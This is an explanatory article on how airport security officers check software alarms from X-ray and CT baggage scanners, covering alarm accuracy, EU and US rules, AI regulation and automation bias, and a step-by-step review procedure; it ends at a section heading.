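# How Security Officers Check Automated Threat Alarms Before Searching a Bag

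## What the software flags and where the officer's check comes in

Baggage screening checks bags for weapons, explosives and other prohibited items before their owners enter a protected area, such as the departure gates of an airport. An X-ray machine produces an image of the closed bag, a security officer looks at it, and only the bags that leave a doubt are searched by hand. For decades officers had no help with the image, but many machines now run software that also analyses it and draws a coloured frame, called an alarm, around anything that resembles a threat. Many of these alarms are wrong. At many checkpoints, the officer at the screen decides whether an alarm justifies opening the bag.

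Airports have the most detailed rules for this check, and much of the published research comes from them. EU law and most studies call the officer who views the image a "screener". A different person, the search officer, usually opens the bag.

### One bag, from the belt to its release

Suppose a traveller puts a cabin bag on the belt with a laptop, a block of cheese and a metal pen inside. The scanner takes images as the bag passes through, and the software analyses them at once. Most of the companies surveyed by CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, reported processing times between a tenth of a second and a few seconds (*Report on Commercial AI Systems*, 2023).

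The image then appears on the officer's screen, perhaps with one frame around the cheese and another around the pen. The officer searches the whole image, judges what is inside the frames and decides whether to clear the bag, usually within seconds. If the officer clears it, the bag rolls on to the traveller. If not, it goes to a second station, where a search officer can examine the cheese itself. The search officer typically tests the bag for traces of explosive and searches it by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*).

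### Flat images and CT images

A conventional X-ray machine shows a bag from only one side, so the items inside overlap in the image. The officer has to distinguish a laptop, for example, from whatever lies above and below it. Newer machines add a second view at about a right angle to the first, and an object that is hard to make out in one view is often clear in the other.

Computed tomography (CT), also used in hospitals, produces a three-dimensional picture of the bag. The scanner spins around the bag and takes hundreds of images from slightly different angles, which a computer combines, as the manufacturer explains in Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security*. The officer can turn the picture on the screen and, on most systems, look at single slices of it. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) reports that CT scanners also detect explosives better than two-view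 machines do. Besides their price, their drawbacks are that the spatial resolution is lower than in a flat image and that officers need training before they can rotate and slice the picture quickly enough for a busy lane.

### An alarm on a material, an alarm on an object

The frame around the cheese and the frame around the pen come from different kinds of software, which affects what the officer can do about each.

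An explosives detection system (EDS) estimates from X-ray measurements what material a region of the bag is made of, and raises an alarm if the estimate fits an explosive. Harmless organic matter, such as cheese, can fit too. A second look at the screen may not settle much in these cases. CASRA notes that officers sometimes had difficulty telling bare explosives from harmless organic mass in 2D images, and suspects from observation at airports that CT has not removed the problem.

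Automated prohibited items detection (APID, with the complete system usually called APIDS) recognises objects by their shape. Developers train a neural network on hundreds or thousands of images of each type of item until it can pick out guns, knives and other sharp objects, and in most products also gun parts, ammunition or tools. Its mistakes differ from those of EDS. Companies told CASRA that it sometimes mistakes metal pens and e-cigarettes for folded knives, heavy zips for ammunition, and mobile phones for power banks. An officer who looks inside the frame will often recognise an item such as a zip, so on-screen checking probably helps more with APID alarms than with EDS alarms.

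Most APID products draw a box around the suspected item but, by default, don't show what type of item it might be or how confident the software is. The software doesn't learn from officers clearing its false alarms, and none of the companies plans to let its product adapt while in operation. Some explained that because nearly every bag is harmless, a system that kept learning might stop raising alarms altogether, since that would almost always be correct. The companies collect feedback and issue updates instead.

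A checkpoint can run an explosives detection system (EDS) alone or together with software that detects guns and knives. With EDS alone, the officer can't tell from the absence of a frame on the image whether the bag contains a gun or knife.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a lane and 10 of them contain a prohibited item. The software raises an alarm on 9 of those 10, and also on 600 of the 9,990 harmless bags. These rates are realistic, though at the favorable end of the published range. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20% for current two-view EDS machines. The figure of 10 bags is invented for the arithmetic, and bombs are far rarer.

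| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of bags that contain a prohibited item | 10 of 10,000 bags, or 0.1% |
| Hit rate | Share of bags with a prohibited item that raise an alarm | 9 of 10 bags, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless bags that raise an alarm | 600 of 9,990 bags, or 6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alarms that are right | 9 of 609 alarms, or 1.5% |
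| Compliance | How often the officer acts on an alarm, right or wrong | The officer sends 61 of the 609 bags to search, or 10% |
| Miscue | An alarm on a harmless object while a real prohibited item lies elsewhere in the same bag | The frame is around the cheese, and the bag also contains a knife |
| Automation bias | Tendency to accept what a machine indicates, or to overlook what it does not indicate, without enough checking | The officer glances at an image without frames and clears it |

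Officers' own decisions also have a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and Sterchi and colleagues point out that for people the two rise and fall together. An officer who sends every bag to search has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The software's makers face the same trade-off when they decide how much suspicion should trigger an alarm, and they usually prefer to catch more threats and accept more false alarms. US detection standards limit that choice by setting a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For APID products, the companies that gave figures to CASRA reported hit rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false alarm rates that averaged below 5%. Each company tested on its own images, so the figures give only a rough idea of performance and can't be used to compare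 products.

The number in the table that people find hardest to believe is the PPV. Software that catches nine threats in ten, and bothers only six harmless bags in a hundred, is still wrong in more than 98% of its alarms. The formula shows why. With prevalence *p*, hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*,

PPV = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, most alarms come from harmless bags. The PPV therefore depends on *p* as well as on the software, so a figure measured in one place can mislead badly in another.

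*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* describes an expert's review of 33,819 X-ray images on which both human inspectors and a detection model had already decided. The model had correctly rejected 8,288 of the 8,627 images that contained contraband, a hit rate of 96%, and wrongly rejected 4,952 of the 25,192 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of about 20%. Its PPV, the share of rejected images that contained contraband, was therefore 63%. That figure depends on how common contraband is, and a quarter of these images contained it. If only one bag in a thousand did, the same hit and false alarm rates would give a PPV of about 0.5%.

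The same counts also show why one would want both a person and a machine. The inspectors caught 339 items that the model had missed, and the model caught 840 that the inspectors had missed. The inspectors raised far fewer false alarms, on about 5% of the harmless images. (The tally has no category for items that both overlooked, so both hit rates may be flattering.)

Most experiments with officers share this high prevalence because, at realistic rates, a participant would have to screen thousands of harmless bags to see one bomb. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 24% of the bags contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, and the simulated EDS raised 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones, a PPV of 60%. Officers in a real lane have much weaker grounds for taking an alarm seriously than officers in that experiment had. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found in *Automation reliability, human–machine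 system performance, and operator compliance* that compliance depended on the PPV, so compliance rates from the laboratory should not be applied directly to the checkpoint.

Low compliance with alarms is not a fault in itself. If 1.5% of alarms are right, an officer who can read the image well ought to overrule most of them. The officer should be judged on whether the 9 bags with a real threat are among the 61 that go to search. APID alarms probably have a higher PPV than EDS alarms at equal error rates, because travellers forget pocket knives and scissors in their bags, while hardly any carry a bomb.

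When threats are rare, officers also become less inclined to report them, and they miss more. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threat image projection (TIP), which many airports use to counter this. The system inserts recorded images of prohibited items into the images of real bags and gives officers feedback on their performance.

### Three ways to use an alarm

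An airport or its regulator has to decide what happens between the alarm and the search. With on-screen alarm resolution, the officer sees every image, judges whether each alarm is right and may release the bag without a search. The officer can then correct both kinds of software error, by clearing cheese that set off a false alarm and by stopping a bag with a knife the software missed.

Under automatic referral, the officer loses the first of these powers. Every bag with an alarm goes to further screening, whatever the officer thinks of the image. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), who compared the two arrangements for EDS, call this one an "automated decision". It removes the risk that an officer dismisses a real bomb as another false alarm, but it creates more work. At the false alarm rates above, between 6 and 20 of every 100 harmless bags would go to the search officer. Huegli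 and colleagues say some countries still let officers resolve alarms on the screen because of this extra work.

In alarm-only viewing, the software analyses every bag and the officer sees only the images with an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an officer would look at about 5 images for every 100 harmless bags instead of all 100. However, if the software misses a threat, no officer sees the image. Alarm-only viewing makes little sense with EDS alone, which does not detect guns or knives, and it became practical only with APID. The European Commission (2023) allowed APID software to analyse images in place of the officer, who must resolve its alarms. In 2026, World Border Security Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* reported that a product sold for this purpose had received European approval, and SeeTrue (2026), another vendor,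 announced a demonstration at Nashville airport.

Installing APID does not commit an airport to any of the three. Most companies with a product in live use told CASRA that either the officer resolved its alarms on screen or staff handled them at the recheck station.

### Where the software is in use

EDS has been used at airport checkpoints for years, but APID is much newer there. CASRA found that by August 2023 a few companies had put a system into permanent operation at an airport, while most of the others were testing or planning a trial. In October 2024, the Dutch security authority confirmed that software from Smiths Detection met the EU standard and additional national requirements, according to ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier to Receive* (2024). Airport Technology reports that the German Federal Police later certified the company's software for one of its CT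 models.

The largest deployment with published details is at Frankfurt. The airport's operator, Fraport, announced on 22 January 2026 (the date given by Passenger Terminal Today) that APID software was running in all terminals, on more than 50 CT scanners. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* presents the deployment as a first in Europe, but CASRA counted earlier installations, so it is probably a first only in scale. Fraport says checkpoint staff make the final decision on any item the software detects. It gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, and does not say whether officers still view the images without alarms.

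The United States came to APID from a different starting point, with software that detected explosives and officers who looked for everything else. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, described this arrangement when it ordered more than 300 CT scanners for its checkpoints, with officers rotating the image to inspect it (TSA, 2021). Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* reported from a congressional hearing that in April 2024 the scanners still drew a red box around suspected explosives, while officers had to spot firearms and knives themselves. David Pekoske, then head of the agency, told the hearing that a peak summer day could bring well over 6 million images and that reviewing them without a break was very tiring, according to CDO Magazine. He wanted software trained on all prohibited items,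 as "a machine assist". The agency's innovation task force also tried out a Pangiam product that highlights such items in CT images, and the TSA later listed the assessment in a report on its demonstrations.

By May 2026, the TSA's stated plans included APID. The United States described those plans to other governments in the region in *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a working paper for a meeting under ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body. The TSA wants the software to detect more kinds of item with fewer false alarms, so that officers can "focus on alarmed bags". It also promises human oversight of complex or ambiguous cases and tools that support the officer's expertise without replacing it. Focusing on alarmed bags could mean that officers look harder at the flagged images or that they stop looking at the others.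 Pekoske's remark in 2024 that officers "won't view quite so many images" suggests the second.

Installations began within weeks of that paper, or possibly before it. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software had received TSA certification for use with one make of CT scanner. The company had first installed it in lanes for pre-vetted travellers at Indianapolis during the Indianapolis 500 motor race, then in several such lanes at airports serving World Cup host cities. In its own statement before the tournament, the TSA (2026) mentioned only CT systems with "AI-driven image analysis". In August the agency also certified prohibited-item software from Smiths Detection, according to Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026), though certification allows the software to be deployed but does not mean that it has been.

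All this is small compared with the US system. AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits* reported that the TSA had 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July 2026, and many airports still ran older X-ray machines next to them. In most US lanes, officers probably still get a frame around suspected explosives at best and have to find knives without the software's help.

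## What the rules let the officer decide

Officers cannot always act on their own judgement of an alarm. At every checkpoint, limits called decision bounds determine which alarms an officer may clear from the image, which alarms require another check of the bag, and how quickly the officer must decide. The European Union (EU) publishes an outline of the bounds for its airports, which depend on the kind of alarm and sometimes on the age of the scanner. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps its bounds confidential. The EU and the US government have also begun to regulate threat-detection software as artificial intelligence, which raises the question of how much difference the officer's check makes.

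### The EU rules, alarm by alarm

The main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566*, which has applied since 1 April 2023. It amends Regulation 2015/1998, which contains the detailed rules for screening people and baggage at EU airports. An airport may screen a cabin bag by hand, with a conventional X-ray machine, with an explosives detection system (EDS), with a test for traces of explosive, or with dogs in combination with a hand search. Automated prohibited items detection (APID) is also allowed, but only in combination with EDS. An officer on a lane with APID can therefore see both EDS and APID alarms in one image, and has different powers over each.

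The officer has the most freedom with an APID alarm. Staff must resolve every one "to the satisfaction of the screener", so as to reasonably ensure that no prohibited article reaches the secure part of the airport or an aircraft. The published rule sets no method, time limit or required degree of certainty, and it doesn't list items that always need a search. An officer who looks inside the frame and recognises a heavy zip may return the bag to the traveller unopened. The word "reasonably" probably rules out clearing frames without looking at them, but it is hard to infer much more from it.

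When an EDS raises an alarm, staff must screen the bag again using "an additional screening method", whether the EDS has detected explosive or chemical material or an item in the bag has prevented it from detecting such material. A second look at the same image would not meet this requirement, even if the officer is sure that the framed object is something harmless, such as cheese. In effect, the law makes referral automatic for this type of alarm.

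Older scanners are exempt if the airport installed them before 1 July 2023 and uses them without APID. On these scanners, officers may resolve an EDS alarm to their own satisfaction, but only when it is clear what the article is. An officer who thinks a framed block is probably food but cannot identify it must send the bag for screening by an additional method.

One more rule applies whether or not there is an alarm. If the officer cannot determine whether a bag contains a prohibited article, staff must reject the bag or rescreen it until the officer is satisfied. A missing frame is therefore no permission to release a bag whose contents the officer can't make out. (Where an airport uses EDS with APID, the software may analyse the image in the officer's place, so there may be no officer to have that doubt.)

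| Alarm | What the officer may do | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| APID alarm | Clear it from the image, or send the bag to search | Resolve every alarm to the officer's satisfaction |
| EDS alarm on a scanner installed since 1 July 2023, or on any scanner used with APID | Pass the bag on, but not clear it from the image alone | Screen the bag again with an additional method |
| EDS alarm on a scanner installed before 1 July 2023 and used without APID | Clear it from the image if the article is identifiable | Screen the bag again with an additional method if the article's identity is unclear |
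| No alarm, officer views the image | Clear the bag, or send it to search | Reject or rescreen the bag if the officer cannot tell whether it contains a prohibited article |

When the bag with the cheese and the metal pen goes through a new scanner with both kinds of software, the officer may dismiss the frame around the pen but not the one around the cheese, so the bag still goes to the second station. On a scanner from 2021 without APID, the pen has no frame, and an officer who recognises the cheese can clear the bag.

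The exemption covers only scanners in use without APID. On a literal reading, officers therefore lose the power to clear EDS alarms from the image as soon as an airport starts using APID on an older scanner. At the false alarm rates that Huegli and colleagues gave, up to a fifth of harmless bags would then need a second check. This could lengthen the queue at the search station, even if the airport bought the software to reduce its officers' work.

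The European Commission explained the 2023 changes only in general terms, citing the evolving threat and recent developments in technology. The most likely explanation is that officers can check an object's shape on the screen better than its material, and that missing a bomb is far worse than missing a pocket knife.

 The same alarm rules cover the bags that airport staff and other people who are not passengers carry into the secure area.

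The European Commission has since amended the parent regulation, but the 2025 and 2026 amendments did not change these points. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) requires people who operate X-ray and EDS equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test, both for their first certification and for each renewal. This requirement has applied since 1 January 2026. Officers who do not complete the renewal within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their entitlement to do the job. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) sets minimum standards for EDS equipment according to its installation date, with a stricter standard for machines installed from September 2027. It contains nothing on APID and does not change the cut-off of 1 July 2023.

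### What the EU keeps unpublished

There are three standards for APID software, but the published rules do not specify which items it must detect, how reliably, or with how many false alarms. Those requirements are in a separate text, Commission Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005, which the Commission does not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often alarms would be correct if the software only just met the standard, and have to rely on figures such as those that companies gave to CASRA.

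The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the EU's basic law on aviation security, provides a basis for this secrecy. The Commission must generally publish measures that directly affect passengers, but detailed measures that contain sensitive security information count as EU classified information, as do the reports of the Commission's airport inspections.

The unpublished decision also contains "additional provisions" on screening cabin baggage, according to the 2023 regulation. Some of them may narrow the officer's powers further, so the table above shows the most that the published law allows, which may be more than officers are allowed to do in practice.

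National governments can narrow these powers too. Under Regulation 300/2008, a member state may apply stricter measures if it bases them on a risk assessment and keeps them proportionate to the risk. Nothing in the published text would stop a country from requiring a search after every APID alarm. The Netherlands already had national requirements on top of the EU standard when it approved Smiths Detection's software. Each state also has its own security programme, parts of which it gives only to operators with a "need to know", and each airport must write its own. A traveller whose bag is searched after a knife alarm cannot tell whether the officer was unsure or was required to search it.

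### What the TSA publishes and what it withholds

Much of the public material on US screening is about equipment, such as the TSA's scanner orders and the plans for AI in the 2026 paper for ICAO. None of this material states whether an officer who is confident that an alarm is false may release the bag, which the EU regulation covers in a few lines.

For checked baggage, TSA's *Checked Baggage Roadmap* at least names an On-Screen Alarm Resolution Protocol, so officers evidently can resolve some explosives alarms from the image. TSA also wants a "regionalized" version within the United States. This probably means that officers at one site would judge images from several airports, though the term could cover other arrangements.

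US regulations treat screening procedures, officers' test scores and equipment performance data as "sensitive security information", which the TSA may share with people who need it for their work but not with the public. An outsider can learn that on-screen resolution exists, but not which alarms it covers, how long an officer has to resolve one, or how often officers get it wrong.

### Baggage software as "high-impact" AI

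Another set of US rules is public, and it applies to the software because a federal agency uses it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. The memo attaches extra duties to "high-impact" AI. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), AI counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for what officials decide or do, and the decision or action affects rights or safety in a legal, material, binding or significant way.

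The memo places some uses in this category by default, including many in law enforcement and many that rely on biometrics. An agency can remove a particular tool from the category by finding that it does not meet the definition. Otherwise, the agency has to follow minimum practices for managing the tool's risks. FedScoop's examples include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring for harmful effects, a fail-safe, and a way for people to contest the outcome. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the tool.

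The TSA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes an annual inventory of its AI. In the 2025 inventory, released in January 2026, FedScoop counted 51 active uses that DHS had classed as high-impact and 108 that it had not. It counted another 46 that DHS had first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. If DHS had classed those 46 as high-impact, the high-impact share of active uses would have been 47% instead of 25%.

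It is unclear whether the department now classifies baggage detection as "high-impact". The previous administration's framework had separate labels for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, and the department put the automated identification of suspected contraband in suitcases in the safety group, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The 2025 inventory replaced the two labels with a single finding by the department's chief AI officer and a field for the reasons, according to DHS AI Explorer, an independent site for browsing the entries. The old label suggests that baggage detection would now be "high-impact", but the department could have reconsidered when the system changed. FedScoop's examples from the new inventory don't settle the question because they come from immigration enforcement and hiring. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading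 DHS use case for AI* (2026) likewise reported that the customs and immigration agencies accounted for more than half of all entries.

The inventory is also an imperfect guide to what is in use. FedScoop later reported that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had been operating for a year before the inventory listed it as in use. The department also deleted some entries during 2026, including one for a TSA customer-service assistant, so the January totals may no longer hold.

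### Whether human review justifies a lower class

The officer's check matters to the department's argument for downgrading the 46 uses. FedScoop reports that the department downgraded most of them on the grounds that the technology supports a decision but is not the principal basis for it. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were only normalised address data and did not themselves decide anything important for anyone.

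The department's position has some merit. Almost any software that an official consults has some influence on what the official does, and a category that included all of it would do little to help find the dangerous cases. The memo's wording also supports the department to some extent. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told FedScoop that the definition sets "a pretty high definitional bar". On that view, critics of the result should blame OMB's definition before they blame the department. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, was more critical, calling the classifications "jarring to see".

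The fullest reply to the department, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, appeared in early 2025, before the memo, and dealt with the 2024 inventory. Most of its argument still applies because the OMB memo then in force also used the phrase "a principal basis". The article argues that because the phrase uses "a" rather than "the", a principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, and there can be several. It also argues that the department had often treated review by a person as enough to take a tool out of the category.

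The best example in the Just Security article is a border surveillance system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. The department decided that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before acting. Just Security responded that the system's purpose is to start a process in which agents locate, intercept and detain people. The article adds that people tend to defer to automated output, which makes their review a weaker safeguard than it appears.

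A baggage alarm resembles the border system in that it starts a process which a person can stop. Suppose officers clear nine alarms in ten from the image, as in the invented lane with 609 alarms and 61 searches. The department could fairly argue that an alarm which officers usually overrule is not the basis of their decisions. But most of the 61 bags would probably have gone straight back to their owners without the frame, so for those travellers the alarm was an important factor. The consequence is usually a short delay and a stranger's hands in one's luggage, which is much less than detention at a border. (US constitutional law puts its own limits on such searches.)

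Safety is the stronger reason for a high-impact label, because wrongly releasing a bag can lead to deaths, and the software can contribute to that mistake by raising no alarm. If the officer looks less carefully at an image without a frame, the software still influences the decision despite human review. If the checkpoint shows officers only the flagged images, no human reviews the others, and the department's argument fails for the bags that the software has wrongly passed. Under automatic referral, the argument fails for flagged bags, because the alarm alone sends them to further screening. The argument is strongest where an officer sees every image and may overrule the software whether or not it has raised an alarm.

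Even there, the argument is partly circular. Agencies must test and monitor high-impact AI, which is how they would find out whether their staff catch the tool's mistakes. An agency that exempts a tool because staff review its output also exempts itself from checking that the review works. The TSA does test scanners before certifying them, and federal standards limit their error rates, so a lower classification would not leave baggage software unexamined. But a scanner can pass such a test and still make the officer using it less attentive. A lower classification would be easier to defend if the department published how often officers overrule the software and how often they are right to do so.

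### The EU's AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this weakness of human review. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must enable these people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it if necessary, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. It must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output ("automation bias").

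Article 14 would fit an officer at a screen well, but it does not apply directly to airport scanners. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists Regulation 300/2008, the aviation security law, among the laws for sectors that keep their own rules. Only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in these sectors, and Article 14 is not one of them. It affects aviation security indirectly, through Article 102, which adds a paragraph to Regulation 300/2008. When the Commission adopts detailed measures on the technical specifications, approval and use of security equipment that involves AI, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight.

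This puts the duty on the Commission, which writes the rules. It will affect airports and software companies only when the Commission next changes the equipment rules. Because Article 14 has to be "taken into account" rather than "applied", the Commission could decide that the present alarm rules already give officers enough control and leave them unchanged.

Companies may still find the rules harder to avoid in the EU than in the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Its preamble excludes systems that solely assist the user or improve efficiency. A company might try to describe its APID software in those terms, much as DHS describes its tools as supportive, although software for finding weapons plainly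 serves a safety purpose. The new duty should apply whether or not the software is classed as high-risk, because the paragraph in Regulation 300/2008 refers to AI systems in general.

The 2026 revision also changed the timetable, which is easy to misread:

- Article 102 has applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission's duty already exists.
- The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
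- They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under Annex I.

Aviation security is in Section B, so Article 14's requirements will still have to come through the sector's own rules, and the August 2028 date does not by itself bind the makers of baggage scanners. According to the preamble, those rules are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course", without a deadline. The Commission's amendment of February 2026 came before the duty took effect. In the meantime, the revision allows member states to let companies test such systems in real conditions if they first set up a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

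If the Commission writes Article 14 into the baggage rules, it will need to consider how the power to override fits with them. An EU officer may not disregard most EDS alarms, because the bag has to go through another method. The two rules are probably compatible, since Article 14 requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate" and staff can still release the bag after the second check. The override then comes later and is based on better evidence than the image.

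Automation bias is harder to turn into a rule. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also sees difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. At a checkpoint, the software company could arguably satisfy the awareness requirement by putting a warning about over-reliance in the manual, but the airport decides how many images an officer sees in an hour and how long the queue is.

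## Checking the image and handing over the bag, step by step

EU law lets officers resolve object alarms to their own satisfaction but does not explain how to examine the image. Guidance for the people who train officers gives some of that detail. *Training of Security Screening Personnel* (2008), from the airlines' trade association IATA, covers viewing an image, searching a bag and responding to a weapon. *Checkpoint Roles*, from the training website X-Ray Screener, describes how the staff of a lane divide this work. Both assume that officers find suspicious items themselves, without software that draws a frame around a knife. Several steps in the table are therefore inferred from research, and the order of the steps is a reasonable reconstruction, not an official procedure.

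| Step | The officer's choices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alarm type | Explosives alarm, object alarm, both or neither | EU rules, which attach different powers to each |
| 2. Find the marked object | Judge the frame as a whole, or isolate the object that caused it | Inferred from research and from scanner displays |
| 3. Identify the object | Use the second view, turn or slice the CT image, or adjust the picture | Training material and TSA testimony |
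| 4. Ask what harmless object would look the same | Name one and test it against the image, or treat the object as unidentified | Inferred from known false alarms |
| 5. Inspect the rest of the bag | Continue until the whole image makes sense, or refer what remains unclear | Researchers' recommendation |
| 6. Decide | Clear the bag, refer it to search, or escalate to a supervisor | Published rules and guidance |
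| 7. Record the decision | Log the alarm, the decision and the result of any search | Guidance for searches and confiscated items; inferred for cleared alarms |

### From the frame to a decision

The officer checks the alarm type first because it determines how much they can resolve by looking at the image. On most EU scanners, an explosives alarm sends the bag to another check whatever the officer thinks, so ten seconds spent deciding whether a framed block is cheese would be better spent examining the rest of the bag. For an object alarm, a careful look at the image may be the only check needed.

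A likely mistake is to treat an explosives alarm as if it were about a shape. The officer looks inside the frame for a weapon, sees none and clears the bag. This would probably appear in the lane's records as explosives alarms cleared within a second or two. Differences between scanners make the mistake easier. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35*, manufacturers colour materials and display alarms in their own ways, so an officer who moves between two makes has to learn both.

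The officer then has to find the object that caused the alarm. In a flat image, the frame encloses everything in the path of the X-rays, which may include a shoe, a cable and a toothbrush as well as the suspicious item. An officer can easily judge the most conspicuous object instead of the one that caused the alarm. If the machine frames the same region in both views, the object must lie inside both frames, which often rules out most of the candidates. Some CT scanners can display the marked region on its own, and a few let officers draw a region and isolate it. An officer who has judged the wrong object may not notice, but the search officer will find that the description doesn't fit what is in the bag.

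Colour helps with the third step. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the usual scheme, in which white areas are empty or nearly so, darker and stronger colours show denser material, and black shows material that no X-rays got through. The colours also sort materials into three broad groups by atomic number. Most explosives are in the lowest group, but so is a great deal of food, so colour can narrow the possibilities but can't identify the material. IATA advises searching the bag by hand when the image has dark areas that the X-rays could not penetrate.

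To judge an item's shape, the officer can compare the two views or rotate the CT image. In *Role of Technology in Aviation Security*, Gould and Wilson (2023) told the US Congress on behalf of the TSA that officers can also scan through items and virtually remove a laptop from a CT image to look for signs of tampering. Many scanners also have brightness, contrast and edge controls.

Officers should not dismiss an object because the second view doesn't show it. TSA's *Artfully and well concealed fiberglass knife detected, uncovered* (2021) describes an officer at Juneau airport in Alaska who saw the faint outline of a possible knife in one view but could not find it in the other. He thought at first that it looked like a comb handle, but he sent the bag to search anyway, and it contained a knife. TSA mentions no software alarm, only the officer's own suspicion, but the same reasoning applies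 inside an alarm frame, because a second view that shows nothing doesn't explain what appeared in the first.

In the fourth step, the officer tries to name a specific harmless item that the object could be. "Probably something electronic" is too vague to test, but an e-cigarette has a battery and a mouthpiece that the officer can look for. Known causes of false alarms, such as pens, e-cigarettes and heavy zips, are good candidates to try first. If none fits, the object is unidentified, even if it doesn't look much like a weapon. Under X-Ray Screener's material, officers select for search any item that they cannot positively identify, and IATA wants staff to remain suspicious of such an item until they have identified it. A supervisor can check this step by asking officers what the framed object was in a bag they have just cleared. An officer who can't answer probably cleared the bag on a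 general impression.

The officer keeps inspecting the image even after finding a convincing explanation for the alarm or deciding to refer the bag. Huegli and colleagues recommend that officers send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search but still inspect its image for guns, knives and bombs, partly because the software misses some bombs that officers can see. The usual error is to check only the area inside the frame. It is also the hardest error to detect, because a bag that leaves the lane with an unmarked knife normally leaves no record of a mistake. An officer could look over the whole bag before judging the framed area, which might make unmarked items easier to find, though a bright frame is hard to ignore for even a few seconds.

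The officer now clears the bag, refers it for a search or escalates. The officer escalates when nobody should open or test the bag yet, either because the image appears to show a bomb or because the people at the lane need help with a weapon. A serious error at this point is to send a suspected bomb down the rollers as an ordinary referral, and nobody notices it until the bag is already on the search table.

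The published guidance on records mostly concerns searches. IATA recommends keeping an accurate record of confiscated items and notes that audits may require written records of hand-searched bags. It also recommends keeping camera footage of the screening point for at least 28 days. None of these measures records an alarm that an officer cleared from the image. A useful record would also include the alarm type, the decision and, if the bag was searched, what the search officer found. Without the search result, someone reading the log cannot tell a correct referral from a needless one. The simulator that Huegli and colleagues used required officers to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag, which is an easy way to record the object's location.

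### Fifteen seconds

The officers in that experiment had 15 seconds for each image, a limit that many airports apply to cabin baggage, according to Huegli and colleagues. IATA's older guidance allowed only five seconds for an image from a conventional X-ray machine, on the grounds that looking longer would not improve the screening and would slow the lane to below 12 bags a minute. Twelve bags a minute is one every five seconds, so the limit seems to be based at least as much on keeping the queue moving as on how long officers need to look. Officers would also find it hard to meet with a CT image that they have to rotate.

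If officers used all 15 seconds on every image, a lane with one officer at the screen would process only four bags a minute. In practice, the limit is a maximum for difficult bags. The officers in the experiment typically decided in about 3.4 seconds on images that contained a bomb.

If the officer checking the image runs out of time, the bag should go to the search officer. IATA's rule was to reject any bag that the officer could not clear within the limit and then use the prescribed secondary checks. The EU rule on bags that the officer can't make out leads to the same result, because an officer who runs out of time is still unsure about the bag. Together, the two rules suggest that a lane should send the bag to search by default, so that releasing it always takes a deliberate act, though airports may implement the limit in other ways.

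Under time pressure, an officer may clear a doubtful bag in the last second to avoid another referral. A supervisor could look for this in the decision times. If an officer clears a much larger share of bags at 14 seconds than at 10, time pressure is probably affecting some of the decisions. It is harder to spot an officer who spends 13 seconds on the frame and two on the rest of the image. If that bag goes to search, the search officer needs to know that nobody has properly examined the area outside the frame.

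EU rules also require officers to take a break of at least 10 minutes from the screen after about 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

### Two fixed views or a CT image

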